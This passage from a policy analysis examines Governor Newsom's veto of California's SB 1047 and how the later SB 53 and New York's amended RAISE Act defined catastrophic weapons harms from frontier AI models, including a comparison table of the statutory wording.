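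This criticism was sound for weapons. The bill would have covered neither the 2022 drug-design program nor DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model. R1 was released four months after the veto, and the Assembly committee's staff later listed it among the world's frontier models. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost under $6 million. But the natural way to catch dangerous small models is to cover more models, and a broader bill would have alarmed the startups and open-source developers whose interests critics were defending.

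Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

Those tests don't work for weapons, though they are sensible for software that screens job applicants or runs a hospital. A person who wants to make a nerve agent can ask a general chatbot for help, which involves no sensitive data and no critical decision by the machine. The same chatbot might otherwise be used for homework, so it would count as low-risk under a rule based on where a company deployed it.

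Newsom also wanted any law to rest on evidence. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, by which he seems to have meant a study of how quickly and in what direction their abilities were changing. He pointed to work by the US AI Safety Institute and to risk studies by his own agencies. Lofgren, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), welcomed the decision and repeated that a framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

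But SB 1047 would have produced some of that evidence by requiring developers to test their largest models and keep detailed records. Newsom could have replied that voluntary testing was already under way, since OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August to give the federal institute access to new models. Those agreements were voluntary, however, so either side could end them.

Newsom did not mention CBRN weapons in the message. Nor did he discuss the definition of critical harm, the undefined term "mass casualties", the exclusion for public information or the catch-all. The closest he came was a reference to "potential national security implications", which he made while disagreeing with people who thought California had no role.

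Newsom also rejected the Chamber of Progress's view of the risk. He disagreed with those who said there was "no problem here to solve", and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. So the veto is poor evidence that he thought the weapons clause was misguided. But his emphasis on "specific, known risks" elsewhere in his veto message suggests some sympathy with Lofgren's complaint about missing evidence.

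Wiener kept defending the choice of harms after the veto. "It's not science fiction at all," he told KQED. He said that people were already trying to do the things the bill described, and that the only question was whether large models would make it easier to knock out the power grid or produce a chemical weapon.

### Weapons in the laws that followed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, again listed CBRN weapons first among its harms, and this time Newsom signed it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that it became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law also kept a size threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the law firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version, effective 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026. The first version had borrowed SB 1047's phrase "the creation or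 use of" a CBRN weapon. The rewrite, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that phrase with SB 53's definition, so the two laws now describe the weapons risk in almost identical words.

| Complaint in 2024 | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| No number of victims | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident |
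| Property damage did not count for weapons | Casualties only | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property also counts |
| Unclear how much help was too much | "Materially enabled" | The model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon, and the developer's conduct materially contributes to the harm |
| Disputed rule on public information | Accessible to "an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models or their derivatives | Accessible in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model |

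The new wording, which Counsel Stack reproduces for California, settles several old arguments, including whether the injured count and how many victims are enough. The 2001 anthrax letters, with 22 victims, would fall short of the required number but could still qualify through property damage if a court treated the mailings as one incident. The Assembly committee's staff listed the public-information exemption among the changes made to satisfy opponents. "Expert-level assistance" excludes trivial help, such as translating a label, but neither law defines the phrase, and a model that outscores virologists on a written test may already provide such assistance.

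The duties attached to the definition are much lighter than SB 1047's. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow them, and report serious incidents. Neither law has SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 anyway.
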